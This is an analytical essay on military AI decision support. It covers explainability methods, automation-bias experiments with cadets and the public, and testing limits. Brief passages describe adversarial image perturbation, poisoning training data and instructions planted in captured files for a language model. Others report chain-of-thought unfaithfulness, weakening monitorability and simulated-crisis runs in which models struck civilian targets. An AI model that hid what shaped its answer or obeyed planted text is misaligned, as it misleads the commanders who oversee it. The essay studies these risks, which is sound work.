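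A large language model that drafts courses of action comes closest to being neither understandable nor predictable. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests such models on military decisions, describes a "predictability problem" in which their behaviour in use is hard to anticipate even when they are functioning as designed. A commander who rewords a request may get a different plan and see no reason for the change. She can still learn that the text will be fluent whether or not it is correct, and that the model sometimes invents facts. Even this limited understanding gives her reason to check every factual claim against another source. The paper also argues that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. How far modern models can be made to meet these definitions is a separate technical question.

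### To whom, for what, and how fast?

Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) concluded in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that a system's predictability and understandability "are not static or universally measurable". Both depend on, among other things, the environment and the user's capacity to understand.

A commander doesn't need to be able to trace a classifier's errors to gaps in its training data, as the engineer who built it might. Article 36 takes the view that a commander need not be a programmer but must know what the system will treat as a target and what effects it will have. She must also have any information that bears on her own decision, and it isn't enough for someone else on her team to have it. The National Academies define a team's situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness that his or her own responsibilities require. If the analyst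 knows that an image is two days old and the commander doesn't, the team has failed by this standard.

Whether someone understands a system well enough depends on the task as much as the person. An officer may understand a vehicle detector well enough to count traffic on a supply road, since a few errors in either direction hardly change the total. The same knowledge may not be enough for her to use it to decide whether a particular van is carrying fighters. For that, she would need to know what the detector cannot detect and what else could look like a van full of fighters.

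The time available also limits what a commander can understand. An officer with 72 seconds per decision, the pace that US Army leaders' plans could imply, has no time to read a three-page explanation. The National Academies committee expected that in fast operations people would rely on what the display shows in real time, while explanations would mostly improve their mental models for later. It also reported a contrary view, that people in combat are too overloaded to evaluate a system at all and must learn about it in training, briefings and debriefings. Neither side expects a commander to work out a system's logic from scratch during a fast operation.

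To call a system "understandable" without specifying the person, the task and the time is a bit like calling a suitcase "liftable".

### What "94 percent accurate" leaves out

Conditions of use matter even when the user, task and deadline stay the same, because classifiers tend to do worse in unfamiliar surroundings. Suppose a target-recognition system produces 1,000 outputs, 900 in ordinary conditions and 100 in unusual ones, such as snow or a new kind of camouflage.

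| Conditions | Outputs | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 882 | 18 | 98% |
| Unusual | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 942 | 58 | 94.2% |

A commander who hears that the system is "94 percent accurate" will expect about one error in every 17 outputs. In the unusual cases, two in every five outputs are wrong, about seven times as many as she expects. In ordinary conditions only one in 50 is wrong, so she is somewhat too suspicious of the system there. The average of 94.2 percent is correct, but it isn't the system's accuracy in either kind of case.

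Average accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If *u* is the share of outputs that arise in unusual conditions, average accuracy is 0.98(1 − *u*) + 0.60*u*, or 0.98 − 0.38*u*. When *u* is 0.1, accuracy is 94.2 percent. If the enemy changes its camouflage and half the cases become unusual, accuracy drops to 79 percent, even though the software is the same. An accuracy figure from peacetime testing therefore depends on an assumption about how often the enemy will do something unfamiliar.

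A confidence score beside each output may not solve this. Statisticians call scores calibrated if, for example, about 85 percent of the outputs scored at 85 percent are right. A program that printed "94.2 percent" next to all 1,000 outputs would pass that test but would not help the commander tell a 98 percent case from a 60 percent case. She needs scores calibrated within each kind of condition, or some other sign that conditions have changed.

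Such a sign would help staff find more errors with the same number of checks. Suppose they have time to check 100 of the 1,000 outputs against another source, and every check reveals any error present. If they choose the 100 at random, they will find about six of the 58 errors. If they can recognise the unusual cases and check those, they will find 40. If they recognise only half of the unusual cases and choose the other 50 outputs at random from the rest, they will still find about 22.

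Useful understanding therefore includes knowing whether the system can handle the case at hand. Endsley put the operator's question this way: can the system handle present and upcoming conditions, "or do I need to intervene?" This is hard to judge when the system gives no sign that it is near its limits, a situation the National Academies singled out for particular attention from researchers. People can provide part of the answer, since an analyst who knows which terrain, seasons and equipment the training images covered can spot a mismatch that the software doesn't flag.

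## Can a system's recommendations be explained and predicted?

*Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, counts rule-based systems and decision trees as understandable because of their structure. Suppose a rule-based program marks a vehicle as a missile launcher if it is longer than ten metres, has at least eight wheels and carries a tube. If the program marks a fuel tanker by mistake, an engineer can find the condition that was too broad and tighten it. Deep neural networks, which handle images and language in current decision-support systems, need separate methods to explain them.

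### Why a neural network is hard to read

A neural network receives an image as a long list of pixel brightnesses. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. For inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, …, weights *w*₁, *w*₂, … and constant *b*, the unit's output is max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*). The next layer does the same with those outputs, and after many layers the network produces a score for "launcher".

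Training software, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It starts with random numbers, compares the network's scores with the correct labels, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes, many times over. The trained network may have millions of weights, none of them labelled with a feature such as "number of wheels". An engineer can print them all and repeat every multiplication without learning which features of the image determined its score.

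A neural network's output can be hard to explain because the effect of one input can depend on another. Suppose a single unit receives a 1 if the image contains a long dark shape and another 1 if there are tyre tracks, and its output is max(0, shape + tracks − 1). When both are present, the output is 1. Removing either one lowers it to 0, so the two contributions add up to 2 although the output is only 1. In a rule-based program, an engineer could see this dependence by reading the word "and" in the code. A large network has a vast number of these interactions, and one unit often responds to several unrelated patterns.

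### What the explanation methods leave out

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran an Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) quotes the programme's aim of creating systems that could explain their rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in future. In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's managers reported that users preferred systems with explanations. They also reported that explanations improved users' work only when the task was hard enough, and that the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse.

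The best-known method, feature attribution, gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. For an image, the result is usually a heat map that colours the most influential areas. Software can produce one by covering each patch of the image in turn and measuring how far the score falls. A more elaborate version, SHAP, adds the features in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. In the two-input unit above, whichever feature comes second adds 1, so each gets half the credit. The split is fair, but it doesn't show that neither feature was enough alone.

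Heat maps can expose a model's mistakes. In a naval example from *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a model produced no clear classification for a fishing boat. It scored "training ship", a mostly civilian class, at 28 percent and "patrol boat", a military one, at 20 percent. The heat map showed that a harpoon had raised the military score. An operator who knows that whaling boats carry harpoons can disregard it.

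Other heat maps are harder to interpret. *SketchXplain* (2026) points out that they often fail to convey what the highlighted regions mean. A bright patch on a van's roof could reflect its shape, its colour or a shadow. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) adds that researchers mostly check how the highlighted pixels affect the score for one class, while users may want to know something else, such as why the model chose one class over another. Lindelauf and Meerveld, who work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, warn in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025) that the explainability of object detectors often degrades when the data change. If they are right, heat maps are least dependable in unfamiliar conditions, when analysts most need them.

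Another method approximates the network with a simpler surrogate model that people can read. To explain one detection, software makes hundreds of altered copies of the image, records the network's score for each, and fits a short formula to the results. The formula might show that the score depends mainly on the tube and the tracks, but it holds only for images very similar to the original. Engineers can also fit a decision tree to the network's behaviour as a whole, but a tree that agrees with the network 95 percent of the time still misrepresents it in the other 5 percent of cases, which may include the unusual ones.

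Example-based explanations show the analyst the training images that the network treats as most similar to the new one. The analyst can see whether those images differ from the new one in terrain or season, but not which similarity mattered. The network might have matched the vehicles or only the light. A related technique looks for the smallest change to the image that would have reversed the answer, such as removing a canvas cover. Usually many changes would reverse it, and the software shows only one or a few.

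These methods can also contradict one another. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which different methods often gave conflicting signals about the same output of the same model. An officer who sees only one explanation cannot notice such a conflict.

### Does written reasoning match the computation?

A language model may look easier to explain than it is, because it can give its reasons in plain English. Many models write a chain of thought, a text of intermediate steps, before they answer, and any of them can write a justification afterwards. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a chain of thought faithful if the request affects the answer through the written steps. If the request can also affect the answer directly, the steps may look plausible without having produced it.

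Researchers test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by planting hints. For example, they might add to a multiple-choice question that an expert favours answer B. If the model then switches to B, a faithful chain of thought should mention the expert. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it 39.7 to 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. An earlier study that Young cites found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The rates depend on how researchers classify the text, and three methods applied to the same cases gave results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

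Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. An officer who reads only the answer is therefore less likely to see the hint acknowledged. In a headquarters, the hint might be a remark in her own request, such as "we believe this is the command post", and the model could return her opinion as if it were an independent assessment.

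Even when a system's steps are readable, a reader may also be unable to tell which ones affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small language models solve mathematics problems, then restarted the solutions 50 times from each step to see how often they reached the same answer. In one solution, two almost identical steps proposed checking for an error. The first made no difference, while the second raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52 to 94 percent. Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps from the text, did much worse than the measurements would have allowed. Du and colleagues didn't test people, but an officer would be working from the same kind of text.

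Newer models may make this worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, found that many properties that help people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. One of the main ways to oversee a model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects models to become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable. Both studies are about catching agents that misbehave, and neither tested military advice. But an army that relies on written reasoning to check its software cannot assume that the next version's reasoning will be as informative.

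### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Mishra and colleagues tested whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong or just make them agree more often. They asked 240 people to judge whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the overall advice. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, written explanations, or both.

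People with the fullest display accepted right advice more often than people with the plainest (77.4 percent of the time against 67.8) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4 percent against 43.8). They still made more correct decisions overall (66.9 percent against 61.8), because most of the advice was right. If people kept behaving this way, the fuller display would lead to fewer correct decisions once less than about 47 percent of the advice was right. In targeting, it might do harm even when the advice is right more often than that, since accepting a wrong target can be far worse than rejecting a right one.

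Most of the harm came from the separate verdicts, which cut the share of wrong advice that participants rejected from 41.9 to 35.8 percent. Written explanations alone made no clear difference. Participants trusted the advice more when the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement didn't indicate accuracy. Disagreement didn't change their decisions. An analyst might similarly take agreement between a radar track and an image model as proof, even if the same decoy had made both wrong.

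Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose a task that participants mostly couldn't check for themselves. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates judged whether a language model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems were correct. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

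| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the full chain of thought helped people recognise right answers and barely changed how often they accepted wrong ones. This result is more favourable than their conclusion that chains of thought persuade people without informing them. The one-sided argument fits that conclusion better. It led people to accept the most wrong answers, and they rated it the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it. People who saw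 arguments for and against an answer were best at rejecting wrong ones, but the groups were small and the improvement over no explanation was only about seven judgements in a hundred.

Other studies also find that explanations can raise confidence more than accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made participants more confident in a language model's answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnoses became 9.1 percentage points less accurate when a biased AI advised them, even with explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations led people without AI experience to trust wrong suggestions 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for people with experience.

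There is also good evidence that explanations can help people work with AI. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* reports a meta-analysis of 89 experiments in which transparency improved error rates, speed and situation awareness, although it may have increased over-reliance when the model was wrong. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers and radiologists performed better when they saw a score with a heat map than when they saw the score alone. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations that quoted the evidence for a factual claim did not increase people's reliance on wrong advice, compared with no explanation.

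Much of the difference probably comes from what the users could check. A heat map directs a radiologist to a spot on an X-ray that she can examine herself, and a quoted passage lets a reader see whether it supports the claim. Someone who can't solve a physics problem has no way to test a fluent argument about it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) fits this pattern. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. A link to the image and its date may therefore be more useful to a commander than a paragraph of reasons.

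Few of these participants had any military role. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes part of the abstract of a study on military targeting advice. The study found that people tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage, and that explanations reduced this distrust and led to "more thoughtful evaluations". Less distrust is an improvement if the advice is better than people think, but the abstract doesn't report whether people given explanations caught more of the system's mistakes.

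### What testing can establish

Testing measures how often a system is right but doesn't explain why. If the system makes no errors on *n* randomly chosen cases, engineers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 300 tests without an error, up to one output in 100 could still be wrong, and lowering that limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free tests.

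These figures only apply to cases like those in the test. If 30 of the 3,000 images show snow, the error rate in snow could be as high as 10 percent under the same rule. Testing each combination of conditions separately soon becomes impractical. Five kinds of terrain, four seasons, five types of weather and six types of vehicle make 600 combinations, and 300 tests of each would take 180,000 labelled images. Engineers have to choose some combinations to leave untested, and commanders need to know which ones.

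Some recommendations can't be checked against a known correct answer. Testers can check whether a vehicle was a launcher, but they can't rerun a campaign to see whether another plan would have worked better. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few models of tactics or operations have been adequately validated, except those based on physics. They also point out that some uncertainty always remains. Someone who has tossed a fair coin a thousand times knows the odds but still can't predict the next toss. An enemy commander's next move is harder to predict, since he may be trying to do something the software won't predict.

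### New conditions and deliberate deception

Training adjusts a network's weights only until it does well on the training examples. Many different sets of weights would do that, and they can give very different answers for images unlike those examples. If the examples include no snow, nothing in the training favours weights that would also work in snow. A detector that relies on launchers' tyre tracks, for instance, can do as well in training as one that recognises the launchers themselves, but may fail when snow covers the tracks.

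Changes that don't show up in images can also make a system unreliable. Probasco and colleagues note that models for predicting shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They also warn against using software tuned to one dialect of Arabic to judge public feeling across the Middle East. In both cases, the program still produces a neat forecast or score, even though it may be wrong.

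Enemies look for such failures, so a system's error rate on a random sample is a poor guide to its error rate on the cases they will choose. A detector that misses one launcher in 100 on average might miss every launcher under a certain pattern of netting. An enemy that discovers this will put all its launchers under that netting.

An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate, for every pixel, whether making it slightly lighter or darker would lower the "launcher" score. These small changes add up. If a unit has 10,000 inputs with weights of size 0.01, changing each input by 0.02 in the harmful direction shifts its total by 2, even though a person looking at the image might not notice a difference. In the field, the attacker would have to paint a pattern on the vehicle, which is less exact. He could also slip mislabelled pictures into public data that developers use for training,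 or plant a document containing instructions that a language model might follow when it summarises captured files.

### Different answers to the same question

A language model writes one fragment of a word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different pick early in a plan can change everything after it. Engineers can reduce this variation by always taking the most probable fragment, but rewording the request changes the probabilities. Retraining can also change a system's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a review of systems that learn by trial and error, notes that engineers can't easily reproduce a learned policy by training it again.

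*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* measured how much language models' military choices vary. It put GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 through 30 simulated crises each. In each simulation, six imaginary nations, all played by the same model, chose three actions per turn from a menu of 30, for 14 turns. The menu included strikes on five military targets, five civilian targets such as hospitals, and five "dual-use" targets such as power stations. Only the region changed between scenarios, and it was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

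LLaMA struck at least one civilian target in about two thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per run, out of 252 actions. These figures varied little by region. All three models struck dual-use targets about 15 to 17 times per run. The benchmark also gave each type of civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on past attacks. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

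A user who ran GPT-4o once would most likely have seen no civilian strike and might have concluded that it avoided them, but some of the thirty runs included one. Testers therefore need to run a model many times. They also need to try long exchanges, because the early turns looked milder than the late ones. An army that replaces the language model in a platform such as Maven needs to repeat the tests, because the three models behaved quite differently in the same crisis.

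The results are weaker evidence of how a current DSS would perform, because the models were general-purpose ones from 2025 or earlier and were playing governments, not advising a targeting officer. Half the actions they could choose were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and the benchmark has no human players for comparison.

### Judging a system by its behaviour

Many engineers would say that an army doesn't need to see inside a system if it has tested the system's behaviour well enough. People rely on sniffer dogs on much the same basis. The radiologists in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to know why a model had flagged a finding, how certain it was and where it was likely to fail, but they didn't ask for access to its internals. Good testing can answer the last two questions, and whether a commander needs an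 answer to the first is a separate issue.

The argument is strong for narrow tasks. If analysts have checked thousands of a detector's results against what was really there, that record is a better guide to its reliability than a heat map, as long as the software and conditions don't change much.

The argument is weakest for a language model that drafts courses of action. Users can ask it almost anything, experts may disagree about which plan is best, and a supplier can update the model between operations. Testing can still reveal the model's tendencies, as the benchmark did, but it can't show that a particular plan is sound.

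An army can keep testing a system after fielding it. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends that units share performance figures with data scientists and other experts, and appoint officers to record the system's flaws and its users' mistakes. The radiologists learned in a similar way, by forming their own opinion first, comparing it with the AI's, and looking again where the two differed. In war, it is often harder to find out whether the system was right. If a strike destroys a building and nobody on the ground reports who was inside, the unit may record a success even if the system was wrong.

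## How do people respond to a machine's advice?

Even a well-tested system helps a commander only if she relies on it about as much as its reliability warrants. Automation bias means relying on a system too much. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that automation bias erodes people's ability to control a system, because they may favour its output even when other information contradicts it.

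### Acting on bad advice, and failing to act without it

Psychologists divide the errors caused by automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. An officer makes an error of commission when she acts on wrong advice, for instance by putting a fuel tanker on the target list because the software marked it as a launcher. She makes an error of omission when she fails to act because no alert came. For example, if the software hasn't marked a clinic on the map, she may never look for one.

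Algorithm aversion can be as deadly as automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and shot it down. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* gives an opposite case from 2003, in which US Patriot missiles hit friendly aircraft and automation bias seems to have played a part.

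People can accept wrong advice without being biased. If a system is right 95 percent of the time and an officer has no way to tell which outputs are wrong, her best policy is to accept every output. She is biased if she ignores contrary evidence or doesn't look for evidence she could have found in time. Many experiments count only how often people accept wrong advice, so they can't always distinguish bias from reasonable trust in the system.

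### Why a more accurate system can invite more over-reliance

A research review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. One likely reason is that most people would start to skip checks that rarely find an error. If each check takes five minutes, staff who check everything spend 50 minutes for each error they find when the system is 90 percent accurate, and more than eight hours when it is 99 percent accurate.

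Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and its users catch 60 of the errors and miss 40. An upgrade then halves the errors to 50, but the users relax and catch only five, so they miss 45, slightly more than before. If a further upgrade cuts the errors to ten and users catch one, they miss only nine, far fewer than at the start. But they now miss 90% of the errors, up from 40%, which matters if the rare errors are also the most serious.

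*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experts followed bad advice on a task from their own profession. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8 percent of mammograms correctly, compared with 79.7 percent when it was right. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The product was imaginary and no patient depended on the answers, so the drop might be smaller in a real clinic. Still, the wrong suggestions misled doctors who could read the images themselves.

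### An experiment with 9,000 people

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on a military task. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented the adult population, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city residents.

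Participants used a guide to wing and tail shapes to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, with ten or seven seconds to answer. The test pictures hid some features partly or completely.

After each answer, a supposed team member gave a recommendation, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training, and whether the recommendation was right or wrong. Besides these eight combinations, there was a ninth condition in which participants received no advice and could not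 change their answers.

The main measure was how often people switched their answer after receiving advice, which they did 23 percent of the time. They switched more in the harder rounds and when the adviser was described as extensively tested. They followed the human more often than the AI when the advisers were described as well tested, but followed the AI more often when the advisers were described as still in testing. People who did better in practice were less likely to switch after AI advice. The rate fell from more than 25 percent among those with no correct practice answers to 18 percent among those with perfect scores.

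Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI by combining familiarity with the subject, experience of using AI or programming, and answers to two quiz questions. They expected a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. The results fitted this expectation, as the estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. They interpret this to mean that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot use it about as much as they should.

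The switching rates don't fully support that interpretation, because switching can be right or wrong. The average participant got 53 percent of the practice pictures right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to an extensively tested adviser. A lower switching rate among the experts might mean better judgement or only more stubbornness.

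Horowitz and Kahn provide better evidence on this point in an additional analysis of participants who had scored below 60 percent in practice. About half of the changes made after AI advice were improvements among those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most. Among people who were bad at the task, those who knew more about AI seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad.

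The fall to 16 percent is uncertain because it comes from a curve fitted to the data, and the published coefficients give 16 percent only at a background score of 1. Nobody scored above 0.86, where the curve gives about 19 percent. Few people scored near the top, and only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly. The position of the peak is also unclear. In the raw averages, switching was highest near the average score of about 0.22, but the fitted curve peaks at about 0.42, which is higher than at least three quarters of participants scored. An army therefore couldn't use these results to decide how many hours of AI lessons would take its officers past the peak.

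### Cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited all 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the test. They compared these cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Both groups had an average age of about 22.

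| Measure | Public (702) | Cadets (236) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers right | 52% | 77% |
| AI knowledge score, from 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Switched after advice, according to the tables | 23% | 14% |
| Switched after AI advice, according to the text | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Switched after human advice, according to the text | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Switched when adviser was "extensively" tested, text | 11.7% | 8.5% |
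| Switched when adviser was still in testing, text | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easy rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easy rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, share of easy rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The switching rates in the paper's tables are about twice those in its text, and Kahn and colleagues don't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the two sets of figures divide by different totals. Suppose a group receives 1,000 pieces of advice, half from an AI and half from a human, and changes its answer after 121 of the AI's recommendations. Dividing 121 by all 1,000 pieces of advice gives 12.1 percent, while dividing it by the AI's 500 gives 24.2 percent. If the text divides by all the advice, its rates for AI and human advice should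 add up to the overall rate in the tables. The public's rates of 12.1 and 11.1 percent do add up to the overall 23.2 percent, but the cadets' rates add up to 12.6 percent, a little below the 14 percent in the table, so the explanation fits the cadets less well.

If this is right, the rates in the text should be roughly doubled. The comparison between the groups hardly changes, because the cadets switched about 60 percent as often as the public in both sets of figures.

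The rates for following wrong advice also need correcting. The 9.0 and 3.9 percent appear to be shares of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, so nobody could have followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues also analyzed only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for differences such as sex and age. In that analysis, the public followed the wrong advice 18.2 percent of the time (uncertainty range 15.0 to 21.3 percent) and the cadets 8.3 percent (4.4 to 12.1 percent). The ranges don't overlap. The researchers used only the easy rounds because people couldn't always check the answer for themselves in the harder ones.

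The figures for rejecting right advice have a more serious problem. By these figures, both groups rejected good advice in about 45 percent of rounds, far more often than they accepted bad advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion. But the cadets had 516 easy rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been right in about half of them, or 258. The paper counts 229 rejections of right advice. For all of those to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in almost nine of every ten rounds with right advice, although they had got 77 percent right during practice. The count therefore probably includes rounds in which a cadet's first answer already matched the AI's right advice, so the cadet had no reason to change it. If so, the experiment doesn't establish how averse either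 group was to good advice.

### Do the cadets trust more accurately?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI advice was better calibrated than the public's. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but they were also much better at recognising aircraft. The public's 52 percent in practice was close to guessing. Someone who can see that the wing tips are the wrong shape can reject bad advice without knowing anything about AI.

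Skill may not fully explain the gap, because the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. But five practice answers are a crude measure of skill, since someone who guesses has an even chance of getting at least three right. The practice was also untimed, unlike the test. A better comparison would match cadets with civilians who had done equally well on many timed pictures.

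The same analysis casts doubt on the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. After adjusting for the other differences, Kahn and colleagues found no evidence that people with more AI background were less likely to follow wrong advice, though with only 870 answers they could have missed a modest effect. The cadets' military training, the academy's selection of its students, or how seriously the cadets took the test may also have mattered.

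The evidence is stronger that cadets paid attention to an adviser's stated quality. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the public barely distinguished between the descriptions. This habit is useful if the descriptions are true. In the experiment, however, a "tested" adviser was wrong as often as one still in testing, so the label was no guide to accuracy. An officer with the same habit would depend on whoever writes the label, and an overall figure such as "94 percent accurate" can hide poor performance in snow.

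The timing of the surveys also weakens the comparison. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had come into wide use. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising aircraft doesn't depend on technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. They seem right about the task, but people's willingness to take an algorithm's advice may well have changed in three years. The public sample also came from nine countries, while the cadets all attended an American academy. Testing young Americans in 2025 would have removed both differences.

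Even with perfect matching, the participants would be students looking at pictures of aircraft. The task resembles an operator's job more than a commander's. A commander usually receives a recommendation that several people have already handled, and she may be tired or under attack. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

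### What serving officers say about trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed a more senior group, officers studying at the Army and Naval War Colleges (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Most were between 36 and 55, and the services draw their future generals and admirals from students at these colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology used in a large war against a powerful enemy. The descriptions varied in nine ways, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control humans kept, and how many civilians died.

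The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. High civilian casualties had the largest effect and brought the average down to 0.47. Officers also trusted systems more if international rules governed them. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

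Lushenko argues that these results contradict scholars who claim that service members defer uncritically to machines. But the officers were rating technologies, and none had to accept or reject a recommendation. What people say about their trust in AI can also differ from how they act. The West Point cadets scored slightly higher than the public on a general measure of positive attitudes to AI, 0.61 against 0.59, yet they followed its wrong advice less often.

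Lushenko's survey is more informative about what officers want to know before they accept a system. Most of this concerns the system as a whole, and some of it is irrelevant to a particular recommendation. An officer may reasonably feel better about software that complies with international rules, but this doesn't help her decide whether the vehicle on her screen is a launcher. The survey's descriptions also told officers how many civilians would die, but a commander has to estimate that number before a strike.

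### Staff officers and language models

Several American military schools and headquarters have tried language models in planning. They report mostly on how useful the models were, and less on how people handled the models' errors.

An experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College, described in Small Wars Journal, used AI for mission analysis, the planning stage in which a staff works out what its orders require and what stands in the way. The AI sped up text-heavy work and filled gaps in the staff's expertise, but people had to check its output for realism and correct its graphics. Relying on AI to fill those gaps is also a risk, because a staff with no logistics officer would gain most from an AI's logistics plan and be least able to find mistakes in it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that users defer more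 to AI when its output is harder to verify.

The Marine Corps had almost the opposite problem in four planning exercises during the 2024–2025 academic year, when the Marine Command and Staff College gave a small number of students access to a language model. A War on the Rocks article on the exercises describes how group dynamics or other planners' expertise could sideline the AI. It recommends reorganising planning teams so that AI becomes "more than an optional add-on". Some of this may be algorithm aversion, but a team that ignores a chatbot because a colleague knows more is behaving sensibly. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how good the ignored suggestions were.

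Planners at US Forces Japan have used language models in real campaign planning, not just in exercises. One of them writes in War on the Rocks that AI made it much quicker to produce and revise coherent plans, but could not settle which of several competing objectives should come first. A commander may not notice when a plan that reads smoothly leaves that choice unmade.

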